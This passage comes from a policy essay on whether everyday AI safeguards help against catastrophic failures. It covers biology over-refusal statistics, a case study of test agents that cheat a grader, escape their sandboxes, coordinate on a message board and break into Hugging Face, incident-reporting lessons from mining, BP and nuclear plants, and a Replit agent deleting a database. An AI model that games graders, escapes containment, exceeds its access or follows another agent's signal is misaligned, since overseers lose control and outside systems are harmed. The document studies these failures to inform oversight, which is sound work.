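A filter that blocks too much can also weaken defenses, because people who prevent epidemics ask many of the same questions as someone trying to start one. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Safety filters also blocked investigators at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, after a July 2026 break-in.

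The average refusal rate understates how much mistaken refusals affect biologists. The newest version of Anthropic's weapons filter refuses 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 requests in every million. If one request in a million came from a real attacker, and the filter caught it, the other 499 refusals would be mistakes. Most users would never notice because few of them ask about pathogens, but biologists would notice constantly.

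LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* gave AI agents 61 routine research tasks and 46 that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of models and supporting software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for the hazardous ones. In nearly every combination, the agents refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

Systems that refused more hazardous tasks also refused more routine ones (the correlation was 0.91). LatchBio thinks the filters were reacting to words such as "pathogen". The experts had deliberately kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks, which is somewhat unfair to the filters, though a real attacker would do the same. Company filters caused most of the refusals. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

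In BioTIER, by contrast, almost every model answered almost all of the harmless questions, and even the strictest answered 75%. SecureBio asked short, direct questions, while LatchBio assigned longer tasks adapted from published research. The same model could therefore be helpful to a student but unusable for a professional virologist.

Anthropic accepted many false refusals to release its most capable model sooner. It released the model as Mythos 5 and as Fable 5, a version for general use with extra blocks on biology and hacking (Anthropic, 2026). At first, Fable 5 sent almost every biology question to the less capable Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. By August the company had rewritten the filter's rules with expert advice, and these handoffs fell by about 85%.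 Fable 5 still hands over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't rely on it.

Anthropic says Fable 5's hacking filters also block a large share of the requests the company considers low risk, because it wants to be confident of catching the dangerous ones. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic relaxed the limits on looking for software flaws.

The companies address false refusals with verified access, which gives a less restricted model to people who prove they have a legitimate reason to use it. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers this to biologists using its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. BioTIER's 149 questions for verified researchers are based on a similar arrangement. A program like this could greatly reduce the burden of a strict public filter on legitimate users, because the company would no longer have to use the same settings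 for a vaccine laboratory and an anonymous stranger.

Checking people's identity doesn't show what they will do, though. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, and the bird flu researcher appeared to be affiliated with a credible institution. A verification program would have to assess institutions and projects as well as identities, and keep monitoring people after giving them access. It might also exclude researchers in poor countries or small laboratories, who may find it harder to prove their credentials even when they work on the diseases that matter most.

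### Removing the knowledge

These measures do little for a model that anyone can download, because users can turn off the filters and don't need an account. One alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In its trends report, AISI described early evidence that this can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, though it was still unclear how precise and effective the technique would be in practice.

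AISI tested the same approach on downloadable models of proteins in October 2026. It found that filtering the training data removed the targeted abilities without much damage to others, but that further training might restore the removed abilities.

Tools for cleaning training data could help prevent both everyday harms and catastrophes, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest for hate speech and explosives. Hacking may be harder to address this way, because a model probably learns much of what it needs from ordinary code, which no company would remove.

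## A severe failure examined: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to. Safeguards meant for more ordinary harms affected the case in three ways. OpenAI's routine security monitoring had picked up signs of the problem weeks earlier. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards its customers get. Afterwards, filters on commercial models blocked part of Hugging Face's investigation.

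### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent caused most of the trouble, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Each copy of a model, called an agent, was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access.

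The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two employees of METR (a group that evaluates AI models) and a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not do as intended. They had worked out the expected answers by cheating but wrongly believed that the automatic grader would also check how they had got them. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the grader.

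In its technical report, OpenAI writes that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on other companies' services and later gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research network. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. The damage was far from catastrophic, but OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" because no human directed the attack.

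| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Work continues |
| June 27 | A security tool detects agents scanning OpenAI's research network | Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity crashes an internal service | Staff find that agents have taken control of the service, and rebuild it |
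| July 7 | Hacking tests resume | – |
| July 8 | Agents get back onto the internet | OpenAI doesn't notice |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops them |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| July 19–20 | A security tool at OpenAI raises another alert | Staff begin stopping the tests and connect them to the break-in |

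OpenAI made the connection when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation and, according to The Decoder, had already contacted the FBI.

### Why the warnings didn't stop the tests

OpenAI's ordinary security monitoring tools detected this unusual problem. On June 27, staff traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym and found that the test's agents were using a message board. OpenAI hasn't explained why staff let it continue. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so tracing the alert to ExploitGym could have made it look harmless.

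The response on July 5 was more vigorous. Staff took the damaged service offline, removed the credentials that agents had shared, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control and told the software's maker about the flaw. As a side effect, rebuilding the service also erased the message board. These were sensible software repairs, but they didn't change the agents' willingness to get around restrictions. Within about a day of the restart, agents had found another way out.

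OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating with one another. The team that had seen this behavior in late May could have told them, as could the staff who handled the June alert. A security engineer can tell that an intruder has taken over a server, but it may take someone who studies model behavior to see why cooperation between supposedly isolated agents is alarming. OpenAI concedes that such behavior doesn't fit neatly into its usual categories of safety or security incident, and it seems to have had no clear rule about whom to tell.

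Poor communication can't be the whole explanation, because one warning did reach senior executives. The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed them months before the incident to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. In The Straits Times' version of the article, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), executives reply that the tests must move as fast as possible so that the models can come out on time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a further passage in which the employees say that no new security measures followed. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

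The June decision may have been better than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts its hacking tests produce. If there were 100 a year and only one came before a real break-in, a rule of stopping every time would cause 99 needless interruptions. That rule might still be justified, but the staff on call that day didn't have it, and they had no way of knowing whether their alert would be followed by a real break-in.

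Outsiders can't answer these questions. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to events from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the observations in May, and METR didn't examine how OpenAI responded or whether its remedies were adequate. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that OpenAI's technical report contains none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether the staff on June 27 misunderstood the danger or understood it and felt they couldn't stop the test.

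### The safeguards OpenAI left out

OpenAI had a good reason to run the tests without its usual filters. A filter might make a dangerous model look harmless, hiding what the model could do for someone who got past the filter. OpenAI (2026) says it aimed to estimate the models' *maximal* hacking ability, which helps it decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

After the incident, OpenAI tested how the missing safeguards would have performed. Some of them belong to Codex, its tool for writing software.

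| Safeguard | What it does | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Block high-risk hacking | They would have flagged high-risk answers in ExploitGym |
| Codex's standard instructions and surrounding software | Keep agents within their task | The tendency to compromise outside systems can fall to less than 1% of the baseline |
| Automatic review | Has a second model check actions that need special permission | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
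| Reasoning monitor | Searches an agent's written reasoning and actions for misconduct | It would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face |

The result for filters is the least informative. The agents' assigned work was hacking, so a filter that flagged hacking would presumably have flagged an obedient agent too. It would have stopped the test without identifying which agents had left the sandbox.

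The figure of less than 1% is more impressive, since it measures the behavior that caused the harm. But it comes from experiments that OpenAI ran on its own models after the incident and calls preliminary. OpenAI doesn't give the baseline rate, and it says only that the tendency *can* fall this far. Even a 99% reduction might not have prevented the incident. If it had applied evenly to the roughly 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and a single agent found and shared the 14 Hugging Face credentials that enabled the attack. But many agents joined because others had already started, so with so few willing to begin, the attack might never have got going.

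Automatic review and reasoning monitors matter more here, because a company can watch a model without making it refuse its task. OpenAI could have let the agents attack their assigned targets and raised an alarm when they attacked anything else. The purpose of the test explains why there were no filters, but not why there was no monitoring. OpenAI already had reasoning monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but wasn't running them on these tests.

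Its estimate of a full day's warning probably overstates how much notice those monitors would have given in July. The estimate applies to the system OpenAI had in place by late August, after it had studied the incident and made its monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior. A monitor built with knowledge of one attack ought to catch that attack, so its performance on a different one would be better evidence of how well it works.

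Still, automatic review was designed for the everyday risks of coding agents, and OpenAI's tests suggest that it can also recognize a much more serious failure, which is evidence for a positive r in the two-part model. But r depends on where a safeguard runs as well as how well it works, so a monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous actions it reviews still has an r of zero for a test it doesn't cover.

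### Cheating, and agents that declined

The incident also grew out of common, minor faults in training. OpenAI found that its agents had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and earned a high score.

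Anthropic's experiment had shown that learning to cheat on coding tasks can lead a model to worse behavior. OpenAI's evidence is less controlled, because OpenAI looked back at training runs and had no otherwise identical model that hadn't learned to cheat to compare against. Still, the connection is easy to believe because the attack was an attempt to cheat.

Much of the motive came from bad test questions. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Routine maintenance, such as removing impossible questions or rewarding agents for reporting them, might have prevented much of the trouble. But OpenAI says it had already fixed the vast majority of the cheating methods it had observed, so fixing most small faults evidently wasn't enough.

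The models' training in good conduct only partly carried over to this situation. Some agents read the message board, judged the attack unethical and left. Another recognized that it shouldn't harm real systems and paused, but it continued after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took for authorization. Training a model to refuse harmful requests from users may help little when the request comes from another copy of itself. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

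### The blocked investigation

Hugging Face had to reconstruct the intruders' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff first tried leading commercial models. They had to submit large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' filters blocked it because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers and finished in hours.

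Some commentators took this as proof that safety filters weaken defense. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that attackers don't respect guardrails and that defenders need open models to keep up. His company's business depends on such models, though he also had direct experience of the problem. Willison, an independent software developer, thinks the case shows that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

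Sacks and Delangue commented before anyone outside the two companies knew where the attack had come from. Hugging Face had guessed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. The attacker was actually a developer testing its own models with reduced safeguards. The case is a poor example of guardrails restricting only defenders, because more safeguards on the attacking models might have prevented the attack.

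The block hindered Hugging Face's analysis, but nobody has measured by how much. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours rather than the usual days, but that compares using AI with working without it. It doesn't say how long the failed attempts took or whether a commercial model would have done better than GLM 5.2. It says that running GLM 5.2 itself had the incidental benefit of keeping the stolen credentials in the log on its own systems. A hospital or a small firm would probably have lost much more time, because few can run a large model themselves.

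Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models. It advised defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and check it before an attack. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its verified-access program. Such access might have avoided the problem if it had been in place for the models Hugging Face tried first.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on which behavior to report, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a test. These changes address the failures of June and July quite directly, although the pause rule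 will help only if people follow it when a release is due.

The company also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, for its newest models intended for release. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, it also delayed its next model, Astra. At least in an emergency, then, OpenAI could increase its safety budget by taking resources from product development. The response is also an example of the warning effect that Cappelen and colleagues describe, since a monitor that had quietly prevented the break-in might not have led to so many reforms.

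It is less clear whether employees will find it easier to raise concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety staff who had helped investigate the incident. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI accused them of breaking rules on sensitive information and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute the company's account and say they fear its handling of the matter has discouraged open disagreement about safety.

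### How to read the case

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for security professionals after the first disclosures, treats the escape as a classic containment failure. It describes the techniques as familiar, but an agent combining them without supervision as new. Much of this holds up, since stricter isolation would have helped whatever the agents' motives, and people had left credentials exposed on the public internet. But OpenAI's security staff had already responded conventionally on July 5, and the agents escaped again because nobody had dealt with their behavior.

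The evidence better supports the view that safeguards are useful but OpenAI didn't apply them where it needed them, provided that "safeguards" means monitoring more than filters. Filters did also hinder defenders, but this happened after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, and the harm was probably modest. Giving Hugging Face better access to commercial models would not have required OpenAI to weaken the safeguards on its tests.

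Nothing published so far shows that protecting customers crowded out protection inside the company. OpenAI hasn't released figures on how it divided money and staff between the two, and the pressure described in the New York Times report was to release models on time. We also can't infer from one incident how often everyday monitoring prevents a serious failure, because such successes rarely lead to a public investigation.

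Even this investigation was tightly limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid but with about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that the company decided who would investigate and what they would see. The investigators couldn't use the research model behind about 95% of the agents, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. They produced detailed and credible findings about the message board but didn't check OpenAI's claims about its production safeguards.

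Legal rules may also miss failures that happen before a model's release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that European rules may not cover a model used only inside a company. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes an American bill that cites the incident but would require companies to report only events outside "structured testing", which seems to exclude the incident itself.

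Anthropic had three similar cases, and Axios reports that Meta disclosed in the following weeks that its models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Similar failures at three companies make it unlikely that OpenAI's was just bad luck, but estimating how common they are would also require knowing how many such tests had no such failure.

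## Incident records: do small failures help to prevent large ones?

A few incidents can't show how often minor failures come before serious ones. Workplace safety has much longer records of both. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich used an insurance company's accident data to argue that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. The injury triangle is a diagram of these numbers with the major injury at the top.

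The triangle has come to stand for two claims. The first is that a workplace with many small accidents is more likely to have a serious one. The second is that small and serious accidents have the same causes, so preventing the small ones also prevents the serious ones. A company that hopes its fraud team will make a catastrophe less likely is relying on the second claim. If small accidents only predict serious ones, a rise in scams may warn the company that something is wrong, but stopping the scams won't fix the problem.

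Rebbitt (2014) points out in *Pyramid Power* that nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original data are no longer available. Later researchers found very different ratios. In British figures that Rebbitt reproduces, construction had 3,569 accidents without injury for each injury serious enough to report, while oil production had 126. A company therefore can't use a standard ratio to predict its number of deaths from its number of near misses.

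### Accidents and deaths in American mines

*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) is the best test of the claim about prediction. Yorio and Moore used the US mining regulator's records of 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. For each mine, they counted the accidents of each severity in one year and checked whether anyone died there the next year. Their data included 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year. They also included years in which a working mine reported no accidents, so they could compare mines that had few or no accidents with mines that had many.

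The table gives their results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1.10 means that each extra accident of that kind multiplies the odds of a death the following year by 1.10.

| Type of accident | Number recorded | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after adjusting for hours worked and other accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
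| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss (reportable, nobody hurt) | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Every kind of accident predicts deaths when considered alone, but larger mines have more workers and so tend to have more accidents of every kind. After Yorio and Moore adjusted for mine size, ordinary injuries had almost no power to predict deaths. Near misses still predicted them. Each near miss has a small effect, but ten would raise the odds of a death by about 22%.

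Even that may overstate the link between near misses and how well a mine is run. About three quarters of the near misses were falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face, and Yorio and Moore didn't adjust for the type of mine. Nearly half the mines produced sand and gravel, mostly from open pits, which have no roof to fall. Near misses may therefore predict deaths partly because they are more common in underground mines, which are more dangerous anyway.

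Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 near misses carry the same risk as one disabling injury. This seems too high. They compared the percentages directly, but in their model each near miss multiplies the odds by 1.08 and each disabling injury multiplies them by 6.63, so 25 near misses raise the odds more than one disabling injury does.

The results also don't quite form a triangle, since injuries with lost workdays predicted deaths less well than milder injuries did. Yorio and Moore found a neater pattern when they grouped mines by the total number of workdays lost or restricted. After adjusting for hours worked, a mine with more than 100 such days had 2.69 times the odds of a death the next year of a mine with none. The odds were 1.75 times as high for mines with 17 to 100 days, and there was no clear difference for those with 16 or fewer. However, they chose these groups after trying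 several groupings and seeing where the effect changed, which makes a neat pattern easier to find.

### Why prediction isn't prevention

Yorio and Moore conclude that mines can reduce the risk of deaths by reducing minor accidents. Their data can't establish this, because they compared mines without changing anything in them and didn't examine whether the accidents had common causes. Suppose the managers of a badly run mine forget to order gloves and neglect the brakes on its trucks. The mine will have more cut hands and more deaths than other mines, so cut hands will predict deaths. Buying gloves will prevent the cuts but won't fix the brakes. It will also make the injury record a worse warning, since the mine will look safer than it is.

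*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) lists the ten most common causes of each kind of accident in the same records. The table compares four of these causes.

| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of injuries with lost or restricted days | Share of near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 29% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 19% | 11% | Not in top ten |
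| Roof falls | 9% | 3% | 73% |
| Handling materials | Not in top ten | 34% | Not in top ten |

Handling materials caused a third of the injuries that led to lost workdays. It wasn't among the top ten causes of death, so it accounted for at most about 10 of the 772 deaths. A mine that prevented all of these injuries would greatly improve its safety statistics but save very few lives. Preventing haulage accidents would improve the statistics less but save many more lives. Whether work on small accidents prevents deaths therefore depends heavily on which small accidents a company chooses to work on.

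Most of the reported near misses are roof falls because American rules require mines to report an unplanned roof fall even when nobody is hurt, but not a truck that narrowly misses a miner. Anyone who set priorities by counting these reports would pay too little attention to trucks.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. Yorio and Moore cite a 1998 study of Finnish construction by Saloniemi and Oksanen as evidence that minor and fatal accidents have different causes. But they also cite a study of British railways by Wright and van der Schaaf, which found that the causes were consistent across levels of severity.

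According to Rebbitt, injury rates have fallen much faster than death rates since the 1990s. If minor and fatal accidents always had the same causes, the two rates should have fallen together. In American construction, Mendeloff and Burns found that death rates tended to be higher in states with lower injury rates. Some researchers blame poor reporting, because an employer can leave a sprained wrist out of the records much more easily than a death. A low injury rate might then be a sign of weak reporting rather than safe work. Similarly, an AI company with few recorded incidents may have a safe product, or it may not be looking hard for them.

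Work on minor injuries can help prevent deaths even if the gap widens. For example, a program that halves minor injuries and cuts deaths by a tenth saves lives but widens the gap. A widening gap is still evidence against the popular assumption that reducing small accidents by some percentage reduces large ones by the same percentage.

### BP's improving injury rates

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former Secretary of State James Baker, then examined safety at all five of BP's American refineries.

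The panel found that BP's personal injury rates had improved significantly before the explosion. Associated Press' *Report Criticizes BP for Poor Process Safety* quotes its central finding, that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials from leaking, burning or exploding. A handrail can prevent injuries from falls, but it doesn't stop a corroded pipe from leaking.

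BP also had relevant warnings. ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries* describes findings that the company had ignored dangerously thin pipes, left equipment tests overdue and failed to learn from near misses at all five refineries. But managers judged the danger of explosion by injury rates, which don't measure it. The U.S. Department of Energy (2007), in an advisory on the case, blamed this practice for a false sense of confidence.

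BP's case is about the closest industrial precedent for the worry that everyday AI safeguards crowd out defenses against catastrophe. BP's success in preventing slips and falls made its managers less alert to explosions, so k was probably above zero. But the published findings concern attention and don't establish that BP spent money meant for pipes on handrails. Baker's panel also looked at BP because a refinery had exploded. Other companies may have had equally good injury rates and sound pipes, so we can't use this case to estimate how often a good record on small harms hides a large danger.

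The Chemical Safety Board called for better incident reporting at BP and new indicators of safety. For instance, a refinery could count small leaks and failed alarms, because these can lead to an explosion. An AI company would repeat BP's mistake if its managers treated a drop in scams as evidence that they could contain a dangerous model. Failed attempts to contain weaker models would be much better evidence of whether they could.

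### How close did it come?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used a method called accident precursor analysis since 1979 to decide which small events matter. For each event, analysts estimate how likely damage to the reactor core was, given what had already failed.

Here is an invented example. A nuclear plant that loses its outside electricity needs backup power to keep cooling the reactor. It has two diesel generators, each with a 2% chance of failing to start. If both fail, there is a 10% chance that staff won't restore power before the core is damaged. When the plant loses outside power, the chance of core damage is therefore

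0.02 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000.

One night a storm cuts the power. One generator fails, but the other starts, and the reactor is unharmed. The analysts treat the failed generator as certain to fail, because it did. They don't treat the working generator as certain to work. They give it its usual 2% chance of failure, so the calculation becomes

1 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

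The Commission counts an event as a precursor if this figure is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The stormy night would be a significant precursor, although nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. The rule about working equipment also counters the tendency to treat a near miss as a success, because the plant gets no extra credit for luck.

The analysts also look for shared causes. Suppose the first generator failed because of dirty fuel, and the second uses the same tank. The second generator's chance of failure might then be 20% instead of 2%, which raises the chance of core damage to 1 in 50. Cleaning the fuel would be a small repair that greatly reduces the risk of disaster. A mechanic cutting a hand on the generator adds nothing to the score, even if it happens every week.

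Precursor analysis therefore keeps the useful idea in Heinrich's triangle, that small events can be learned from, and drops the assumption that all of them lead towards disaster. It also provides information from years without a disaster. Ten events that each had a 1 in 500 chance of damaging a reactor core would add up to 0.02 expected accidents, which is much more informative about the danger than a count of zero accidents.

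Applying this to AI would require a list of the barriers between a small failure and a catastrophe, with a failure rate for each. For misuse, parts of that list exist. Suppose a scammer finds a jailbreak that defeats a model's refusal training, and the same jailbreak works on weapons questions. Suppose also, with invented rates, that the weapons filter misses 2% of such requests and account monitoring misses half of the users who get past the filter. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of getting a dangerous answer without anyone noticing. The jailbreak would be well worth fixing, even if it had only produced a few scam emails.

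However, an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Unlike a storm that hits a power plant, attackers look for weak targets, so failure rates from ordinary use will understate the danger. Developers also replace their models and filters every few months, which leaves little time to measure how often each one fails. For misalignment the difficulty is more basic, because there is no agreed list of the barriers that would have to fail for a catastrophe to happen.

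### What AI incident databases collect

AI has no equivalent of the mining records. The public AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers news reports automatically. The monitor counted about 2,700 reported incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

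We can't tell from these totals how fast AI harms are growing, since journalists may be covering AI more closely and the monitor's methods may have changed. The totals are even less useful for testing Heinrich's claims. Yorio and Moore could adjust for hours worked and include mines with no accidents, but news reports don't record how often people used each system or which systems caused no trouble. Without that information, researchers can't tell whether a company with many small incidents is more likely to have a severe one or just has more customers.

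The databases are also poor sources on causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, explain that an investigator may need an agent's activity logs, its written reasoning and details of the tools it used. Companies seldom publish these, partly because they can contain private information. If an agent sends a customer's files to a stranger, a news report will usually describe the leak. It probably won't explain whether the agent obeyed a hidden instruction on a web page or misunderstood its user, and the two problems need different safeguards.

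Near misses are the largest gap in AI incident records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking them, although mature high-risk industries track them routinely. A database that relies on news and public submissions can include a near miss only if someone outside the company hears about it. The signs that OpenAI missed before its models broke into Hugging Face would have been valuable entries, but at the time only OpenAI could have supplied them.

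Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested eight criteria for picking out the AI incidents that deserve international attention. They based the criteria on practice in health, finance and other fields, and applied them to ten cases. Five cases qualified for the highest level of alert, two qualified for a lower level, and three were discarded. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which was excluded because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Because Gomez and colleagues chose the cases and wrote the criteria themselves, the test checked the logic of the criteria but did not measure how often they would be right.

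The exercise was most useful for harms that look minor one at a time. At the peak, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 nonconsensual sexual images an hour. A reviewer who rated each image separately might never raise an alarm. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend grouping incidents with a common cause and monitoring ongoing harms for unusual changes, as banks do with fraud losses. This could sometimes help against catastrophes too. A sudden rise in successful scams might mean that a new jailbreak is circulating, and the company could then test whether it also works on weapons questions.

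### What companies must report

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents". As Sidhu and colleagues summarize the definition, these are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses don't qualify. Companies must report infrastructure disruptions within 2 days, deaths within 10 days and other serious incidents within 15 days.

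California's law on frontier models, SB 53, also defines "critical safety incidents" mostly by the harm they cause. The theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Another clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk. Gomez and colleagues give the threshold for such a risk as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

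One clause does cover near misses. Even if no one is hurt, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, when the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behavior. New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

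Some of these rules are odd by the standards of precursor analysis. Someone who steals the weights of a model that can help make weapons bypasses the company's content filters and account monitoring at once, and can probably train away the model's refusals. This would be like losing both generators in the nuclear example. Yet the clause on stolen weights doesn't require the developer to report the theft until somebody is injured. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so California's definition would probably cover it only if the agents' evasions counted as deceiving OpenAI.

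Other fields act on warning signs instead of waiting for harm. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report a single case of smallpox. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without seeking to assign blame. Gomez and colleagues propose similar automatic reporting triggers for AI, which would apply when a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, when someone steals a model's weights or when a developer loses control. They argue that reporting must be compulsory because developers are usually the only ones who can see these events and have the least incentive to disclose them.

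Sidhu and colleagues point out that wider reporting duties would mean more work for companies and for the authorities that read the reports. The OECD's monitor already finds about 19 items a day in the news alone. If companies had to report every jailbreak, regulators would have more reports than they could read. A threshold based on how many barriers were left would keep the number down by excluding most bad answers from chatbots, while still covering a theft of weights. But it would depend on companies estimating those barriers honestly, and a company that fears punishment has a reason to overstate how many were left.

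### From reports to safeguards

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for reporting, which is that even perfectly designed policies will miss some harms and that reports could help existing regulators find and address them. This is plausible, but it depends on someone acting on the reports.

Many governments aren't ready to collect and learn from records of AI incidents. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries from public information and found that about two thirds had fairly stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring risks. Only about 40% had such arrangements for responding to incidents and reviewing them afterwards, fewer than 30% for exchanging information and holding exercises across borders, and only about a quarter for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. These are judgments about published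 policies, so they may miss arrangements that governments keep private and overrate ones that exist mainly on paper.

At least one publicized AI incident has clearly led to a new safeguard. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a company's live database after the user asked it to pause changes to the code. Replit quickly introduced protections, including separating the databases that developers experiment on from the ones a business depends on. The same principle would limit the damage from an agent working on something more important, such as a hospital's records. But Replit's change protects only its own customers, and the incident was a serious loss for one business, not a catastrophe.

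OpenAI's new monitoring rules are a better example of a safeguard against severe failure, but they came from the company's investigation of a break-in. There seems to be no published case of a report to a public database or a regulator leading to a safeguard against a severe AI failure. The absence of such cases is weak evidence against reporting, since California's governor signed SB 53 only in September 2025 and regulators may act on reports without publishing them. Without such a case, though, the argument for AI incident reporting still rests mainly on experience in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where investigators can obtain far more information about what went wrong.

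## Public health records: routine programmes and rare outbreaks

Health departments fight common diseases and prepare for rare outbreaks, often with the same nurses and refrigerators. Seasonal influenza kills an estimated 290,000 to 650,000 people a year, while the world had only four influenza pandemics between 1918 and 2009. A country that vaccinates people against influenza every year gets regular practice at importing, storing and distributing a vaccine for adults. Work on a frequent harm should therefore be especially likely to build defenses against a rare catastrophe in public health.

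### Influenza programs in two pandemics

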